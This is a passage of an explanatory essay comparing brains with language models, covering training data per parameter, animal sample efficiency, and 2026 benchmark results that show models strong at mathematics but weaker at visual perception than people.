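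Language models are smaller than brains but get more data relative to their size. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text), nearly two for each parameter. A person of 32 has about 150,000 synapses for each second of experience. A second of experience contains more information than a token, but not enough to make up the difference. By the standards of machine learning, a brain is far too large for the amount of data it gets. A developer with plenty of text and a limited budget would train a smaller network for longer, so the brain's size is probably a poor guide to the best size for a model.

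Animals still learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. Bees learned a matching rule in 60 trials, while AI training sets, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, have grown from billions to trillions of data points. *Adaptive Intelligence* (2024) reviews how quickly animals such as mice learn and suggests ways to make AI systems as flexible. Biology may have most to offer AI developers in this area, but it is hard to use the difference to predict when AI will reach a given capability. Sample efficiency matters a great deal for work where examples are scarce and very little where they are plentiful.

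Current models are also uneven in a way that brain size would not predict. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. But their average fell to 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered four versions of it correctly four times each.

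About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. The choice of questions accounts for some of that share, since 58% of them included an image and the researchers kept only questions that some model had failed. The share also depends on an AI model's classification of the errors, though classification by a second model gave 72%. A comparison with people is more informative. On the original versions of the questions, people scored highest on vision (84%) and lowest on mathematics and algorithms (76%), while models scored highest on mathematics (98%) and lowest on vision (83%). People and models were not tested on identical sets of questions, so only the ranking of subjects within each group is comparable.

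Another benchmark, *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It attributes 53% of failures to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the image did not show directly.

A forecaster who ranked abilities by the smallest brain that has them would have wrongly expected machines to master vision long before mathematics. Bees and jumping spiders see well enough to forage or hunt, but only humans do algebra. Extra computation spent on reasoning before answering does not close the gap between vision and mathematics. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its reliability score fell by 42 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only three on vision.

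AI models have outscored people on some visual tasks. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on how objects in a scene relate to one another, including after something had moved. On questions about which objects were closer or further to the left, people were right 87% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 94%. On questions that involved a distance threshold, such as how many objects were near another, people scored 71% and GPT-6 Astra 86%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. People often failed to update their picture of the scene after an object moved. The tests could not show whether the models' advantage came from scale, data or something else.
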